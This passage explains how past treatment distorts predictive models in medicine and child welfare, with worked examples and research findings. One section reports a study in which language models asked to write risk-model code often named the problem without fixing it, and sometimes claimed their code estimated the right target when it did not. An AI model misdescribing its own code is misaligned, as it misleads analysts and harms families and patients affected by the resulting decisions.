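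The database that Cooper and colleagues used in 1997 recorded normal and missing test results with the same code, so a model could not distinguish patients with normal results from patients who had not been tested. It also recorded each patient's most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital, by which time treatment could have changed them. These are weaknesses because correcting for the effects of past treatment requires features that staff know before they decide how to care for a patient.

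Both corrections need untreated cases, which are scarcest where doctors agree on treatment. The more obvious it is that a kind of patient needs intensive care, the fewer such patients go without it. Software will still produce an estimate for them by extrapolating from other patients, and the output may not show that it has done so. In the 1997 pneumonia records, no patient of any kind had been treated at home, so neither correction could have estimated the risk of home treatment.

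Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* leaving out cases in which the decision is nearly certain, because staff do not need a score to make it. That is reasonable if staff ignore the score for such cases. The pneumonia team could have retrained its models without asthma patients, but someone would have had to make sure that no doctor used them for a patient with asthma.

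Hospitals can also violate the first assumption. When intensive care is full, giving one patient a bed may affect another patient's outcome.

### Families whom services helped

Coston and colleagues tested these ideas on child-welfare screening. American agencies receive more than 4.1 million calls a year about possible abuse or neglect. For each call, a worker decides whether to "screen in" the family, which means opening an investigation that may lead to services. The worker needs to know how much danger the child would be in without an investigation. But if services help a family, the records show no further trouble, and a model trained on those records will rate similar families as low risk.

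The data covered over 30,000 hotline calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, with more than 1,000 features each. The target was whether someone called the hotline about the child again within six months. Earlier models for the county predicted whether the agency would remove the child from home. This outcome exists only for investigated families, so no correction could turn it into an estimate of the risk to a child if the agency did not investigate.

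Coston and colleagues trained one model on all calls and another only on calls that the county had screened out. When they tested both models in the usual way, against recorded outcomes, the model trained on all calls looked better, and the other appeared to overestimate risk. This result is expected if investigations work, because the test counts a correct estimate of untreated risk as an error whenever services prevented the outcome. When they tested the models only on screened-out calls, the two performed about equally. That test is also unreliable, because it leaves out the families the county investigated.

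They therefore used a "doubly robust" test, which estimates the untreated outcome for every call as

s₀(X) + [(1 − T)/(1 − π(X))] × (Y − s₀(X))

Here s₀(X) is the estimate from the model trained on screened-out calls, and π(X) is the chance that the county investigates a call with features X. The second term corrects s₀ using its errors on screened-out calls, weighted as before. Averaged over many calls, the result is right if either s₀ or π is right, which explains the name. On this test, the model trained on screened-out calls had better discrimination and calibration, and the model trained on all calls underestimated risk.

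The test relies on the same assumption about unmeasured causes as the model that scored best on it. The assumption is more plausible here than usual because the features include the call workers' ratings of risk and danger, but researchers still can't check it from the records. In a simulation where the researchers knew both outcomes for all 100,000 cases, the usual test ranked the wrong model first, and the doubly robust test gave results closest to the true values.

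Coston and colleagues also compared the models' scores with social workers' later decisions, evidence that did not depend on this test. If social workers are good judges of danger, the children they removed from home should have had the highest scores and screened-out children the lowest. The scores from the model trained on screened-out calls followed this pattern. The other model rated more cases as high-risk among screened-out families than in any other group.

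At the county's current rate of investigating about half of all calls, the model trained on all calls would have screened out nearly half of the cases that ended in removal, compared with 27% for the other model. The first model's AUC for predicting removal was 0.48, slightly worse than chance, and the second's was 0.62. An AUC of 0.62 is not impressive either, and removal reflects the agency's judgment as well as the danger to the child. Even so, using the first model to screen calls would be hard to defend.

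The usual test also made the model trained on screened-out calls look poorly calibrated across Black and White families, because Black families were more likely to receive the investigations and services that lower risk. Under the doubly robust test, the model was well calibrated for both groups.

Attempts to make a model fairer can go wrong for the same reason. In the simulation, one group was more likely to receive treatment, but a model of untreated risk served both groups equally well. Among people who would have had a bad outcome without treatment, the average score was 0.50 in each group. The researchers then adjusted the scores to equalise the groups' errors, measured against recorded outcomes. The average fell to 0.42 in the group treated more often and to 0.36 in the group treated less often, which put the second group at a further disadvantage.

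### Language models that write risk models

Analysts increasingly use large language models to write this kind of code, and may let the models choose the target. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour. In their own study, they test whether language models detect that past decisions have changed the recorded outcomes.

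The researchers tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, six in August 2026 and five newer ones in September. Each prompt described a dataset, showed ten example rows and asked for Python code to build a predictive model. The child-welfare task used synthetic hotline records, and the correct target was the risk of another call if the county screened the family out. The health care task used a modified version of the synthetic care-management data, and the correct target was a patient's cost without the programme. The employment task used data from a job-training experiment and a comparison group, and the correct target was earnings without training.

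Zhang and Coston wrote seven versions of each prompt and sent each version to each model 30 times. They accepted code that used either of the two corrections, or that trained on everyone with treatment as a feature and set treatment to zero when predicting. The table shows the percentage of responses with acceptable code.

| What the prompt added | Older models: child welfare | Older: health care | Older: employment | Newer models: child welfare | Newer: health care | Newer: employment |
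| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 20 | 23 | 2 | 78 |
| How the intervention may affect outcomes | 51 | 57 | 51 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| The same, with the target stated briefly | 56 | 67 | 79 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| The same, with the target stated fully | 68 | 72 | 78 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| The target in formal notation and the assumption | 93 | 96 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The procedure only | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
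| The target, assumption and procedure | 99 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Without guidance, success depended heavily on the model and the dataset. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 24 of the 34 acceptable child-welfare responses from the newer models, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote none. Zhang and Coston suspect the models did better on the employment dataset because economists have long used it to study treatment effects, so the models may have seen such work in training.

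The prompt without guidance contained enough information for a careful human analyst to raise the problem. It stated that the predictions would inform screening decisions and, in its list of variables, that investigated families received counselling and home visits. However, the models were asked to model the recorded outcome, and they did.

The second row of the table slightly overstates the newer models' ability, because the added context contained most of the answer. It said that screening might have "protective effects", that the code could use the screening decision in training, and that the finished model must not require it as an input. The older models' average of 51% on child welfare also obscures a large difference between them. GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 almost always succeeded, while the other three almost always failed.

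Many responses described the problem in prose but did not correct for it in the code. Among the newer models without guidance, this happened in 57% of child-welfare responses, 40% of health care responses and 14% of employment responses. Of GPT-6 Astra's 30 child-welfare responses, 28 mentioned the problem and none corrected for it. Of the 86 child-welfare responses that described the problem without correcting for it, 63 at least warned that their predictions were not estimates of risk without intervention. An analyst who read the warning could ask for different code, but one who ran the code without reading the explanation would predict the wrong target.

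Misleading claims were rarer. Zhang and Coston counted a claim as misleading if the response said that it estimated the intended target but the code did something else, or if the explanation misdescribed the code. The older models made such claims in 3.8% of responses without guidance and in 8.1% when the prompt explained the context. The extra information apparently led some of them to describe the right approach without implementing it. For the newer models, the rates were 1.1% without guidance and 0.15% with the context explained.

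The models usually did not state what their correct code assumed. When the prompt told them to train on untreated cases, 2.4% of the older models' acceptable responses and 21% of the newer models' named any of the necessary assumptions. An analyst could therefore follow the right procedure on hospital records in which doctors had left patients untreated because they looked well, and get no warning that the estimates were too low.

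Another language model scored the responses, and its assessment of the code matched a human author's in 104 of 105 responses in the main check on newer models. Zhang and Coston did not run any of the code, so the scores show whether each response used a suitable procedure, not how much damage the wrong one would do. In the health care data, only about 0.9% of patients were in the programme, so the formula's treated share is tiny and most predictions would barely change. In child welfare, about half of the families were investigated. Zhang and Coston estimate that 25% of the real Allegheny calls led to another call within six months, and that 30% would have if the county had investigated no one.

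The correction also does not fix other faults in the target. Even the acceptable health care code predicts what patients would cost without the programme, and cost is a biased proxy for how sick they are.

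## Predictions that cause the outcomes they forecast

Past treatment affects the records a model learns from, and once doctors act on the model, its predictions affect later outcomes too. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of 84 works on this problem, describes two hospital examples. In the first, a model predicts which patients will soon be readmitted, so staff give them extra care that may keep them at home. Fybish and Susnjak call this prediction self-negating. In the second, a model predicts death, which may lead doctors to stop life-saving treatment, so that the patient dies. They call this prediction self-fulfilling. If someone later checks both models against the records, the readmission model may seem inaccurate because the extra care worked, while the mortality model may seem accurate because treatment was stopped.

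### Radiotherapy for the wrong patients

Van Amsterdam and colleagues (*Patterns*, April 2025) work out when this happens. They call a model harmful to a group of patients if the group has worse outcomes under the model's treatment rule than under the earlier policy. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment.

The paper's main example is a hypothetical cancer centre that gives all its end-stage patients palliative radiotherapy. Because the treatment has side effects, experts advise the centre to use it less. The centre decides to keep it for the patients likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so these are the patients it was helping most. In the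 formal version of the example, radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours, so they are the only patients it was helping.

As an invented example, suppose the centre has 1,000 patients, half with slow-growing tumours and half with fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 70% of the slow group and 50% of the fast group survive six months. Without it, 30% of the fast group survive that long.

| | Everyone treated: survive | Everyone treated: die | Only slow tumours treated: survive | Only slow tumours treated: die |
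| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow tumours | 350 | 150 | 350 | 150 |
| Fast tumours | 250 | 250 | 150 | 350 |
| All patients | 600 | 400 | 500 | 500 |

When a model gives only two different scores, its AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow tumours and the share of deaths that occurred in patients with fast tumours.

Before: ½ (350/600 + 250/400) = 0.60

After: ½ (350/500 + 350/500) = 0.70

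Overall survival has fallen from 60% to 50%, and the AUC has risen by 0.10. All 100 extra deaths are in the group the model already ranked lower, so they make its ranking look better.

Doctors use some real scores for a similar purpose. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, they use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer partly to avoid overtreating patients with a poor prognosis, on the assumption that more treatment would be futile. Whether the score does harm depends on whether that assumption is right.

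### When a rising AUC means harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that some models are both harmful and self-fulfilling. Their theorem, which underlies the example, covers a very simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth. The earlier policy was to treat everyone or no one. The new rule treats patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold, so one group is treated and the other is not. The mix of patients stays the same.

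Only one group's treatment changes, so only that group's outcomes can change. The AUC rises if the gap between the groups' outcomes widens, either because the group with the better prognosis improved or because the other group got worse. Anyone who knows the earlier policy can work out which group changed.

| New rule | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
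| Treat patients with the best prognosis | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients with the best prognosis | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients at highest risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients at highest risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The model's AUC before deployment does not appear in the conditions. An excellent result in validation therefore gives no protection.

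The table is intended only for judging, after the fact, a model that a hospital deployed without proper evaluation, and it should not be used as a routine test. Few hospitals treat everyone or no one, and doctors often already take features like tumour growth into account. If treatment changes for both groups at once, a rise or fall in the AUC no longer shows whether the model is harmful.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues tested whether the problem requires extreme conditions by calculating outcomes across a grid of 4,840 combinations of group sizes, policies and effects, leaving out those in which the two groups had equal risk. They limited each effect to an odds ratio of 2.5 or less; the fall from 50% to 30% in the example is an odds ratio of about 2.3. Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared even when the treatment was beneficial on average, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1.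 The calculations show that moderate effects are enough to cause the problem, but they used no patient data, so they don't show how often it occurs in hospitals.

### A model that loses accuracy because it works

Now suppose the centre starts by treating no one. Survival is 70% for slow tumours and 30% for fast ones, and a model trained on these records has an AUC of 0.70. The centre uses the model to find the patients most likely to die and gives them radiotherapy, which raises survival in the fast group to 50%. There are 100 fewer deaths and the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60, the reverse of the change in the earlier table. If radiotherapy had raised survival in the fast group to 70%, there would have been 200 fewer deaths and the AUC would have been 0.5, which is no better than chance.

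A hospital that withdraws any model whose AUC drops below 0.65 would therefore withdraw this model and keep the one that caused 100 deaths. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise American and European drug regulators for recommending monitoring that seems to focus mostly on predictive performance.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues that hospitals check deployed models too sporadically and need proper statistical tests. The complaint is fair, since medical practice and patient populations change, and models can get worse for reasons unrelated to their own effects. But a better test would only make the centre more certain that the AUC had fallen to 0.60, without showing that the fall was good news.

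The centre would learn more by tracking who gets radiotherapy and how many patients in each group survive. In the harmful case, it would see survival in the fast group drop from 50% to 30%. Other changes over the same period might also have affected survival, so a randomised trial would give stronger evidence.

### What calibration reveals

Calibration is more informative than AUC here. In the harmful case, the model predicts 70% survival for slow tumours and 50% for fast ones, but only 30% of the fast group now survive, so it overestimates their survival by 20 percentage points. In the beneficial case, it predicts 30% survival but 50% survive, so it underestimates survival by the same amount. A monitor that reports only the size of the error cannot distinguish the two cases.

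If the monitor also reports the direction, the centre can tell that patients with fast tumours are doing worse than similar patients in the training data, but not why. Doctors may have stopped an effective treatment, or other hospitals may have started referring sicker patients. The centre needs treatment records to decide between these explanations.

The other main result in the 2025 paper concerns a model that stays calibrated. Let π₀(x) be 1 if the earlier policy treated patients with feature x and 0 if it did not, and let π₁(x) be the same for the new policy. If μ₀(x) and μ₁(x) are these patients' average outcomes under the two policies, then

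μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) = [π₁(x) − π₀(x)] × E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

If the model is calibrated both before and after deployment, its score equals both μ₀(x) and μ₁(x). The left side is then zero, so one of the factors on the right must be zero too. Either these patients' treatment did not change, or the change did not affect their average outcome.

van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is "useless for decision-making". This goes too far, because the theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts. Suppose the centre had stopped treating slow tumours instead of fast ones. Survival would have stayed at 70% and 50%, and the model would have stayed perfectly calibrated. But half the patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did nothing for them, which is what the experts wanted. The result also concerns averages, so a treatment change that saved some patients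 and killed equally many others with the same score would leave calibration intact.

### Retraining on the model's own effects

The usual response to a 20-point error is to retrain the model. In the harmful case, the new version would predict 30% survival for fast tumours, doctors would continue to withhold radiotherapy, and 30% of these patients would survive. The model would now be calibrated, with an AUC of 0.70, and no one could tell from its accuracy figures that survival used to be 50%.

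*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loop with ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. In its hypothetical example, a model predicts 9% survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, and the hospital offers ECMO only to patients with a predicted survival of at least 10%. These patients go without it and die, so the retrained model predicts 0%. Better ECMO machines might later make the treatment worthwhile for patients like these, but the hospital wouldn't find out because it would have no new cases of treating them with ECMO.

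Balcarcel, van Amsterdam and colleagues still want hospitals to update their models, because patients and treatments change, but they acknowledge there is little evidence on how to do this safely. They also note that TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, does not require developers to report how a model's predictions might affect its later performance.

Retraining can also make a treatment policy switch back and forth. Suppose the centre gives radiotherapy to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 40%. A model trained on untreated patients predicts 30% for those with fast-growing tumours, so they get treatment and 50% survive. The retrained model predicts 50%, so later patients with these tumours don't get treatment and survival returns to 30%. Each model is accurate for the period before its use but wrong once the centre uses it, because its predictions change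 who gets treated.

Computer scientists have studied such loops since 2020 under the name "performative prediction". *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field as a search for models that work well on the data they themselves bring about. If θ stands for a model's settings, D(θ) for the data that result from deploying it, and ℓ for a measure of its error on one case z, the quantity to minimise is the performative risk:

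PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

This solves the problem of models that go out of date as soon as a hospital uses them, but it is still a measure of accuracy. Suppose the centre treats everyone with a predicted survival above 40%. A model that predicts 70% for slow tumours and 50% for fast ones leads doctors to treat everybody, and both predictions come true. A model that predicts 70% and 30% leads them to withhold treatment from the fast group, and both of its predictions come true as well. With squared error as the measure, the performative risks are

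½ (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.23 and ½ (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.21

The method selects the model under which 100 more patients die, because an outcome with a 30% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) raises the general concern that minimising performative risk changes how outcomes develop, and that the effects compound when developers deploy one model after another.

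One response is to choose predictions partly for their good effects. According to Fybish and Susnjak, Khosrowi thinks this could undermine a model's credibility. He is also dissatisfied with correcting for the effects of predictions, because that may give up their benefits. For a hospital, it seems simpler to have the model estimate survival with and without treatment, and to keep value judgments in the rule for deciding whom to treat.

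### Separating the model's accuracy from its influence

A hospital may still want to know how well a model predicts what would happen without treatment. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) studies how to measure this using a randomised trial of the treatment. The control group gives an unbiased AUC, but using it alone discards the treated group's data. Averaging the two groups' AUCs gives a biased estimate. In the beneficial radiotherapy case, the AUC would be 0.70 in the control group and 0.60 in the treated group, so the average would understate the model's AUC without treatment by 0.05.

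This bias can also lead a hospital to choose the wrong model. If a treatment prevents the outcome, the averaged AUC penalises a model for giving high scores to the patients the treatment helps most. Chen and colleagues correct for this by reweighting the treated patients to resemble those who would, or would not, have had the outcome without treatment. In tests on synthetic and real data, their method identified the better model more reliably than evaluation on the control group alone.

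Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a direct test of whether predictions affect outcomes. Before anyone trains a model, staff assign predictions at random and compare what happens to the two groups. If the outcome probabilities under the two predictions have sum s and difference d, the number of people needed in each group is about

N = 3.84 × s(2 − s) / (2d²)

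For fast tumours, where survival is 50% or 30% depending on the prediction, N is 47. If the rates were 50% and 48%, N would be about 4,800. With N people in each group, the test would detect the effect only about half the time, so a reliable test would need roughly twice as many. The formula assumes that predictions affect everyone equally. If the centre tested all its patients together, those with slow tumours, whose survival the prediction doesn't affect, would narrow the difference to 60% against 50%, and N would rise to 191.

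Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that such tests may be too expensive or unethical. In the radiotherapy case, random predictions would mean withholding an effective treatment from some patients at random, so the centre would need the same justification as for a clinical trial.

Repeating a trial after every update would be impractical. *Just Trial Once* (2025) shows how to bound the effect of an updated model using an earlier trial. It assumes that, for a given action, better model performance never makes a patient's outcome worse. The radiotherapy example does not contradict this assumption, because the patients died when the action changed.

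### Life support after cardiac arrest

The best evidence from practice comes from patients in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Doctors predict whether these patients will wake up, and often withdraw life support if the prognosis is poor. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* explains that if the prognosis was wrong, the patient's death makes it look correct. The same problem affects other brain injuries. In *Clinical outcomes and end-of-life treatment in 596 patients*, a study of two Dutch trauma centres, 71% of hospital deaths followed the withdrawal of treatment.

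In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how many such patients might have recovered. Of 2,391 comatose patients at one American centre, 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Three or four experts from a panel of 38 reviewed each case and independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

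| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert | All experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% or more | 913 (63.8%) | 227 (15.9%) |
| 5% or more | 443 (31.0%) | 70 (4.9%) |
| 10% or more | 203 (14.2%) | 18 (1.3%) |

The 63.8% figure emphasised in the abstract is based on a very low threshold. It does not mean that most of these patients would have recovered. The median estimate of their chance of recovery was below 1%. The experts also knew that the patients had died, and had trained in hospitals where withdrawal was common. But they were not pessimistic about every patient. When the researchers included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome, even the lowest estimate was above 25%.

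Studies of patients whose doctors continued treatment suggest that careful prognoses are usually right. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) covers 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose after three days and stayed on life support for at least four weeks. Nobody with two or more unfavourable test results within 14 days had a good outcome a year later. Single tests were less reliable. In the first week, 5 of the 29 tested patients who later did well lacked the pupil and corneal reflexes, which doctors treat as a bad sign.

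The German study is small, and it excluded patients whose doctors withdrew life support early. The excluded patients' test results were at least as bad as those of the patients who did poorly, which makes it less likely that many of them would have recovered. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* also reports no unexpected late recoveries among patients who stayed on life support despite a poor prognosis.

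The danger is therefore probably greatest when doctors act early or on weak evidence, and some do. Guidelines recommend waiting at least 72 hours before making a prognosis, but Elmer and colleagues found that a quarter of the withdrawals of life support for a poor neurological prognosis came within 37 hours. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* reports that doctors limited treatment early for about a third of the patients with an indeterminate prognosis.

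These studies are good evidence that predictions can help cause deaths, but weak evidence about how many deaths were avoidable. They also concern doctors' judgments, not the deployment of a statistical model. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* warns that AI could make the problem worse by learning from the results of its own decisions, and suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. Giving them less weight would help only if enough similar patients had continued treatment. Elmer and colleagues caution that excluding patients who died after treatment was withdrawn leaves an unrepresentative group.

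Researchers can also try to interrupt the loop by setting rules for patient care. The protocol for a trial of fever management after cardiac arrest, *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, forbids doctors to withdraw life support on the basis of a presumed poor outcome until a physician has made a formal prognosis, at least 72 hours after the patient enters the trial. That physician does not know which treatment the patient received and makes no recommendation about withdrawing life support.

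## Patients at highest risk and patients who would benefit most

Even if a hospital chooses the right target, past treatment has not distorted its records, and its model estimates every patient's untreated risk correctly, it can still give its places to the wrong patients. This is because the patients most likely to have a bad outcome may not be the ones it can help.

Most programmes that rank people by risk, including the one whose algorithm predicted cost, assume that benefit rises with risk. This is true if help lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion. A drug that prevents a quarter of heart attacks lowers a 20% risk by 5 percentage points and a 4% risk by only 1. But the proportion may itself depend on risk, as in this invented example of a programme with 100 places:

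| | Higher-risk group | Lower-risk group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Risk without help | 60% | 30% |
| Risk with help | 58% | 20% |
| Events prevented by helping the whole group | 2 | 10 |

A hospital that ranks patients by risk gives all the places to the first group and prevents 2 events, when it could have prevented 10. Its predictions are perfectly calibrated, with an AUC of 0.65 if nobody gets help. If the effects of help on the two groups were swapped, ranking by risk would be the best rule, but the predictions would have the same calibration and AUC.

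If p is a group's untreated risk and r is the proportion by which help reduces it, the benefit per person is p × r. The first group has twice the second group's untreated risk, so it benefits more only if its r is more than half the second group's. Here r is 1/30 in the first group and 1/3 in the second, so the second group benefits more.

For ordinary medical reasons, r might fall as risk rises. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a comatose patient on a ventilator, who will probably have high costs but can't gain much from a care manager. Someone who has just started insulin may have a lower predicted risk, but a well-timed phone call could prevent a complication.

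### Camden's most frequent patients

In the United States, 5% of the population accounts for half of annual health spending, so some programmes have tried to save money by focusing on these patients. In the best known, the Camden Coalition of Healthcare Providers in New Jersey used daily hospital data to find people with frequent admissions, an approach called "hotspotting". After a New Yorker article made the programme famous, other cities copied it with federal support. At that point, the evidence for it was a before-and-after study of 36 patients' spending and a study that compared 149 patients at other sites with matched controls.

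*Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) tested the programme in a randomised trial of 800 hospital patients enrolled between 2014 and 2017. To qualify, patients needed at least two chronic conditions, another admission in the previous six months, and at least two further difficulties from a list that included homelessness, drug use and taking five or more medications. The trial did not use a statistical model to select them. Half received usual care. The other half worked with a team of nurses, social workers and community health workers, who made an average of 7.6 home visits per patient, went with patients to appointments and helped them apply for benefits.

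Within 180 days of leaving hospital, 62.3% of patients in the programme and 61.7% of the control group were readmitted. After adjustment, the readmission rate was 0.82 percentage points higher in the programme group, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.97 points lower to 7.61 points higher. This interval rules out a reduction of more than about 6 points, but not a smaller one that might still be worth having.

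The share of the programme's patients with a hospital admission was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after enrolment than in the six months before, but the control group's share fell by the same amount. Patients could join only if they had been in hospital during the earlier six months, so the starting share was 100% by design. Without a control group, the fall would have made the programme look very successful.

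This is regression to the mean. People's health varies, and those who enrol in a programme at their worst will usually improve. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 20% chance of being admitted to hospital in any half-year, regardless of what happened in the last one. If a programme enrols the 200 or so who were admitted in the first half-year, their admission rate will drop from 100% to about 20% in the second, even if the programme does nothing. The choice of comparison period can reverse the result. When Finkelstein and colleagues used the period from 12 to 18 months before enrolment, admissions among the programme's patients appeared to have risen by 29 points.

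The selection rule found high-risk patients, since more than 60% of the control group were back in hospital within six months, but enrolling such patients in the programme did not reduce their use of hospitals. The programme may have been too weak for people with such difficult lives. The Coalition aimed to give each patient a home visit within five days and a doctor's appointment within seven, but only 28% received both. This was partly because some patients had no stable housing or phone and doctors had few free appointments. In earlier trials, similar programmes for older, less complicated patients had reduced readmissions by 15% to 45%. This fits the idea that people at somewhat lower risk gain more, but those programmes also differed from Camden's in other ways.

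Some patients may also have benefited even though the average effect was zero. *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* (Yang, Wiest and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the data and found that greater participation was associated with fewer readmissions at 30 and 90 days. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because patients who keep appointments with a care team may differ from other patients in ways that also keep them out of hospital. Some of the researchers worked for the Coalition.

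### A risk score for Welsh doctors

While the Camden trial tested an intensive programme without a predictive model, a trial in south Wales gave family doctors a model but no specific programme. The model, PRISM, uses 37 variables to estimate each patient's chance of an emergency admission in the coming year. Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care*, studied its introduction in 32 practices with 230,099 patients.

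The PRISM trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every practice begins without the tool and groups of practices start using it in random order. This lets researchers compare practices that have the tool with those still waiting for it, while adjusting for seasons and longer trends. Each practice received the software, two hours of training and support from local doctors acting as "champions". The Welsh health service was also paying practices to identify and manage the 0.5% of patients at highest risk, but participating practices did not have to do this until they had PRISM.

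Emergency admissions rose by 1% instead of falling. Visits to emergency departments rose by 3%, outpatient visits by 5% and time in hospital by 3%. The cost to the health service rose by £76 per patient over a year (95% confidence interval £46 to £106), although the tool cost only 11p per patient. Patients in the later phase reported slightly better physical health but slightly lower satisfaction, and there was no difference in deaths.

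The 1% figure comes from an analysis of the logarithm of one plus the admission rate, which reduces the influence of patients with very many admissions. On the original scale, the adjusted increase was 5 admissions per 1,000 patients a year, or about 3% of the rate before PRISM. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, whom the policy was meant to help, admissions rose on the logarithmic scale but fell slightly on the original one. This could happen if more of these patients had at least one admission while fewer had very many. Snooks and colleagues' conclusion that the effect increased with predicted risk therefore depends on the choice of scale.

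PRISM's predictions were fairly good, with an AUC of 0.749, similar to that of other such tools, although it underestimated the highest risks and overestimated the lowest. But doctors had little new to offer the patients it identified. A plan to give practices more access to community care teams did not go ahead, and most practices printed lists from PRISM mainly to meet the conditions for the payments. Staff logged in an average of eight times per practice during the trial.

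Snooks and colleagues suspect that the scores and payments together alerted doctors to unmet needs and made them quicker to send patients to hospital. If so, some of the extra admissions may have been good care, although the trial found little evidence that patients were better off. The trial can't separate the effects of PRISM from those of the payments, or show what would have happened if doctors had had an effective treatment for the patients on their lists. But introducing a reasonably accurate risk score in this way did not reduce the outcome it predicted.

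### How to estimate benefit

Choosing patients by benefit requires an estimate of what help would do for each kind of patient. The most reliable source is a randomised trial. Because chance decides who gets treatment, the average benefit among people with features x is the difference between two observed averages. For a bad outcome, it is

benefit(x) = E[Y | T = 0, X = x] − E[Y | T = 1, X = x]

With many features, few people share the same x, so researchers need a way to group them. A common method is the causal forest, which *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) contrasts with the random forest used to predict risk. Both combine thousands of decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits people into smaller groups. A random forest uses splits that separate people with different outcomes, while a causal forest uses splits that separate people with different treatment effects. In Inoue's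 made-up example, one branch contains women over 65, for whom treatment lowers risk by 3 percentage points, and another contains men with systolic blood pressure below 140, for whom it raises risk by 2 points.

Estimates of benefit are much noisier than estimates of risk. Suppose that 1,000 similar patients would have a 30% risk without treatment and a 25% risk with it. If none are treated, researchers can estimate the 30% risk from their records with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. To estimate the benefit, researchers treat 500 of them and compare the two halves. The standard error is then about 2.8 points, twice as large, and the benefit is only 5 points. Estimating the benefit with the same relative precision as the risk would take about 136,000 patients.

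Ranking patients by estimated benefit makes the noise in the estimates worse. Comparing two groups combines the errors in both estimates, and the groups ranked highest will tend to be those whose benefits were overestimated by chance. Risk models can also be trained on far more data, since any hospital's past records will do, while few programmes have run a large trial. A hospital might therefore do better to use a precise estimate of risk than a poor estimate of benefit, provided that risk and benefit are related in the way it assumes.

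### Reminders for students

The City University of New York and the non-profit ideas42 tested text and email reminders for students who had not yet renewed their federal financial aid. In 2017, they randomly assigned half of 25,167 community college students to receive the reminders, which raised the share who applied by the June deadline from 37% to 43%. In a second trial in 2018, reminders raised the share from 38% to 50%.

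Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, used these trials to study which students a college should remind if it could not remind everyone. Because the trials assigned reminders at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of any selection rule by taking the students it would have chosen and comparing those who got reminders with those who did not.

Reminding the students least likely to apply on their own, though the obvious rule, did very badly. Reminding those most likely to apply worked well, and starting with those in the middle and leaving the least likely until last worked best. Part of the reason may be that a text message can help someone who has put off a form but probably won't bring back someone who has left college. Students who were no longer enrolled when the reminders went out responded less.

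A causal forest did better than choosing at random, but its estimates were noisy, and a much simpler model beat it by a wide margin. The simpler model predicts each student's chance of applying without a reminder and assumes that reminders raise everyone's log-odds of applying by the same amount, δ:

logit P(apply with a reminder) = logit P(apply without one) + δ

A δ of 0.25 would turn 37% into 43%. With that δ, a reminder raises a 5% chance by 1.3 percentage points, a 50% chance by 6.2 and a 95% chance by 1.1, so the effect is greatest near 50%. This approach uses the trial to estimate one number instead of thousands and relies on prediction for the rest. For 2017, Athey and colleagues estimate that reminding half of the students under their preferred rule would achieve about 75% of the benefit of reminding them all, compared with 50% for a random half.

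The predictions were very useful here, but the college needed the trial to learn whether to start at the bottom, the middle or the top of the list. The best place to start may be different for other kinds of help. Athey and colleagues suggest that small interventions like reminders work best on people who are already close to acting, which may not be true of a scholarship or a tutor.

### Blood pressure

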